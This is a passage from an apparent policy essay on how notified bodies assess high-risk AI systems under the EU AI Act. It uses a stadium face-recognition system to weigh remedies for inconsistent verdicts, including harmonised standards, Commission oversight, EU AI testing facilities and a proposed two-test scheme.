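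The main obstacles are practical. A provider has to lend its system, and assessors have little reason to volunteer for a test that could embarrass them. Assessors who knew they were being tested would also be more careful than usual. Taking part could be a condition of designation for notified bodies, much as testing laboratories have to compare their results with others to keep their accreditation.

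### Which remedies would change the verdict

The two assessors disagreed because no rule fixed the sample size or the treatment of uncertainty. A harmonised standard could fix both, as could a common specification if the Commission decided to adopt one after all. For the stadium, requiring the 95% upper confidence limit to be below the acceptance criterion would resolve most of the disagreement. The criterion could still vary with the use.

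The other remedies work less directly. Article 38 of the AI Act provides for a coordination group in which all notified bodies must take part or be represented. Its members could agree on the same sentence within a few meetings, and they know better than legislators what a test costs. But they compete for the same customers, so they might agree on the lenient rule, and the Act gives the group no power to impose either rule.

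Under Article 37, the Commission investigates when there is reason to doubt a notified body's competence. It can ask the member state to suspend or withdraw the designation, and can act itself if the state does not. This power is useful against a body with unqualified staff, but it would be hard to use against the lenient assessor, which is competent and has chosen a defensible rule. Results from comparing assessors would give the Commission stronger grounds to act than a competitor's complaint.

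European accreditation bodies review one another, which should stop one country from accrediting assessors that another would refuse. However, the reviewers examine how an accreditation body works rather than the individual tests run by the notified bodies it accredits. They are therefore unlikely to ask why ten misses were acceptable in the notified body's test of the stadium system.

The amendment in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also makes designation more uniform by letting a body that works under several product laws apply only once for designation under the AI Act. The designation then holds for all of those laws. This avoids contradictory decisions about the same body, but a careless decision covers lifts, toys and medical devices alike.

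The Act also provides for EU AI testing facilities, which test systems for the authorities and develop new methods. They do not replace notified bodies, and providers cannot ask them for certificates. But they would be well suited to organise a comparison, since they could keep the reference footage secret and would not risk losing customers.

A mutual recognition agreement could allow an assessor outside the EU, such as a Canadian body, to certify systems against the EU's requirements. This would spare providers a second assessment, but it would not make assessors' methods more alike. A common method would become more necessary because providers would have more assessors to choose from.

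The proposed standard ISO/IEC 26741 addresses another cause of disagreement, that two assessors may be examining different things. One might test only the face-matching model, while the other includes the cameras and the control room. In its summary of the proposal, BSI lists system boundaries, intended purpose and operating context among the things to describe, and argues that inconsistent descriptions make results hard to compare between assessors and countries. BSI offers no data on how often this happens, but New York's uncertainty about whether an audit covers the software or the whole decision is a good example. The standard would not define any assessment procedure, so the two assessors could fill in identical descriptions and still reach opposite verdicts.

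### When everyone uses the same bad test

A reasonable objection to uniform methods is that the common method may be poor. PIP's fraud continued for years under a practice that all notified bodies shared. If every assessor of face recognition used the same bright footage, they would agree closely but all miss the same failures in dim light, and providers would learn to build systems that do well on that footage. If the assessors used different methods, at least one of them might notice the failures.

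The usual answer is to set a minimum and let assessors do more. New York's law lists features of the software that auditors must examine and allows them to examine others. Gerchick and colleagues found that nearly every audit reported only the required groups. This is not surprising when the client pays for the audit and the extra work can only produce bad news.

A better arrangement might be to require each assessor to run two tests. One would be a common test with a fixed sample size and decision rule, and the other would be the assessor's own, designed to cover what the common test leaves out. Customers could compare systems on the common test. If an assessor's own test kept finding faults that the common test missed, the standards committee would have evidence for changing the common test. Two tests would cost more than one, and somebody would have to collect the results. New York City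 has no central collection of its audits, and some employers have replaced last year's report with the new one at the same web address.
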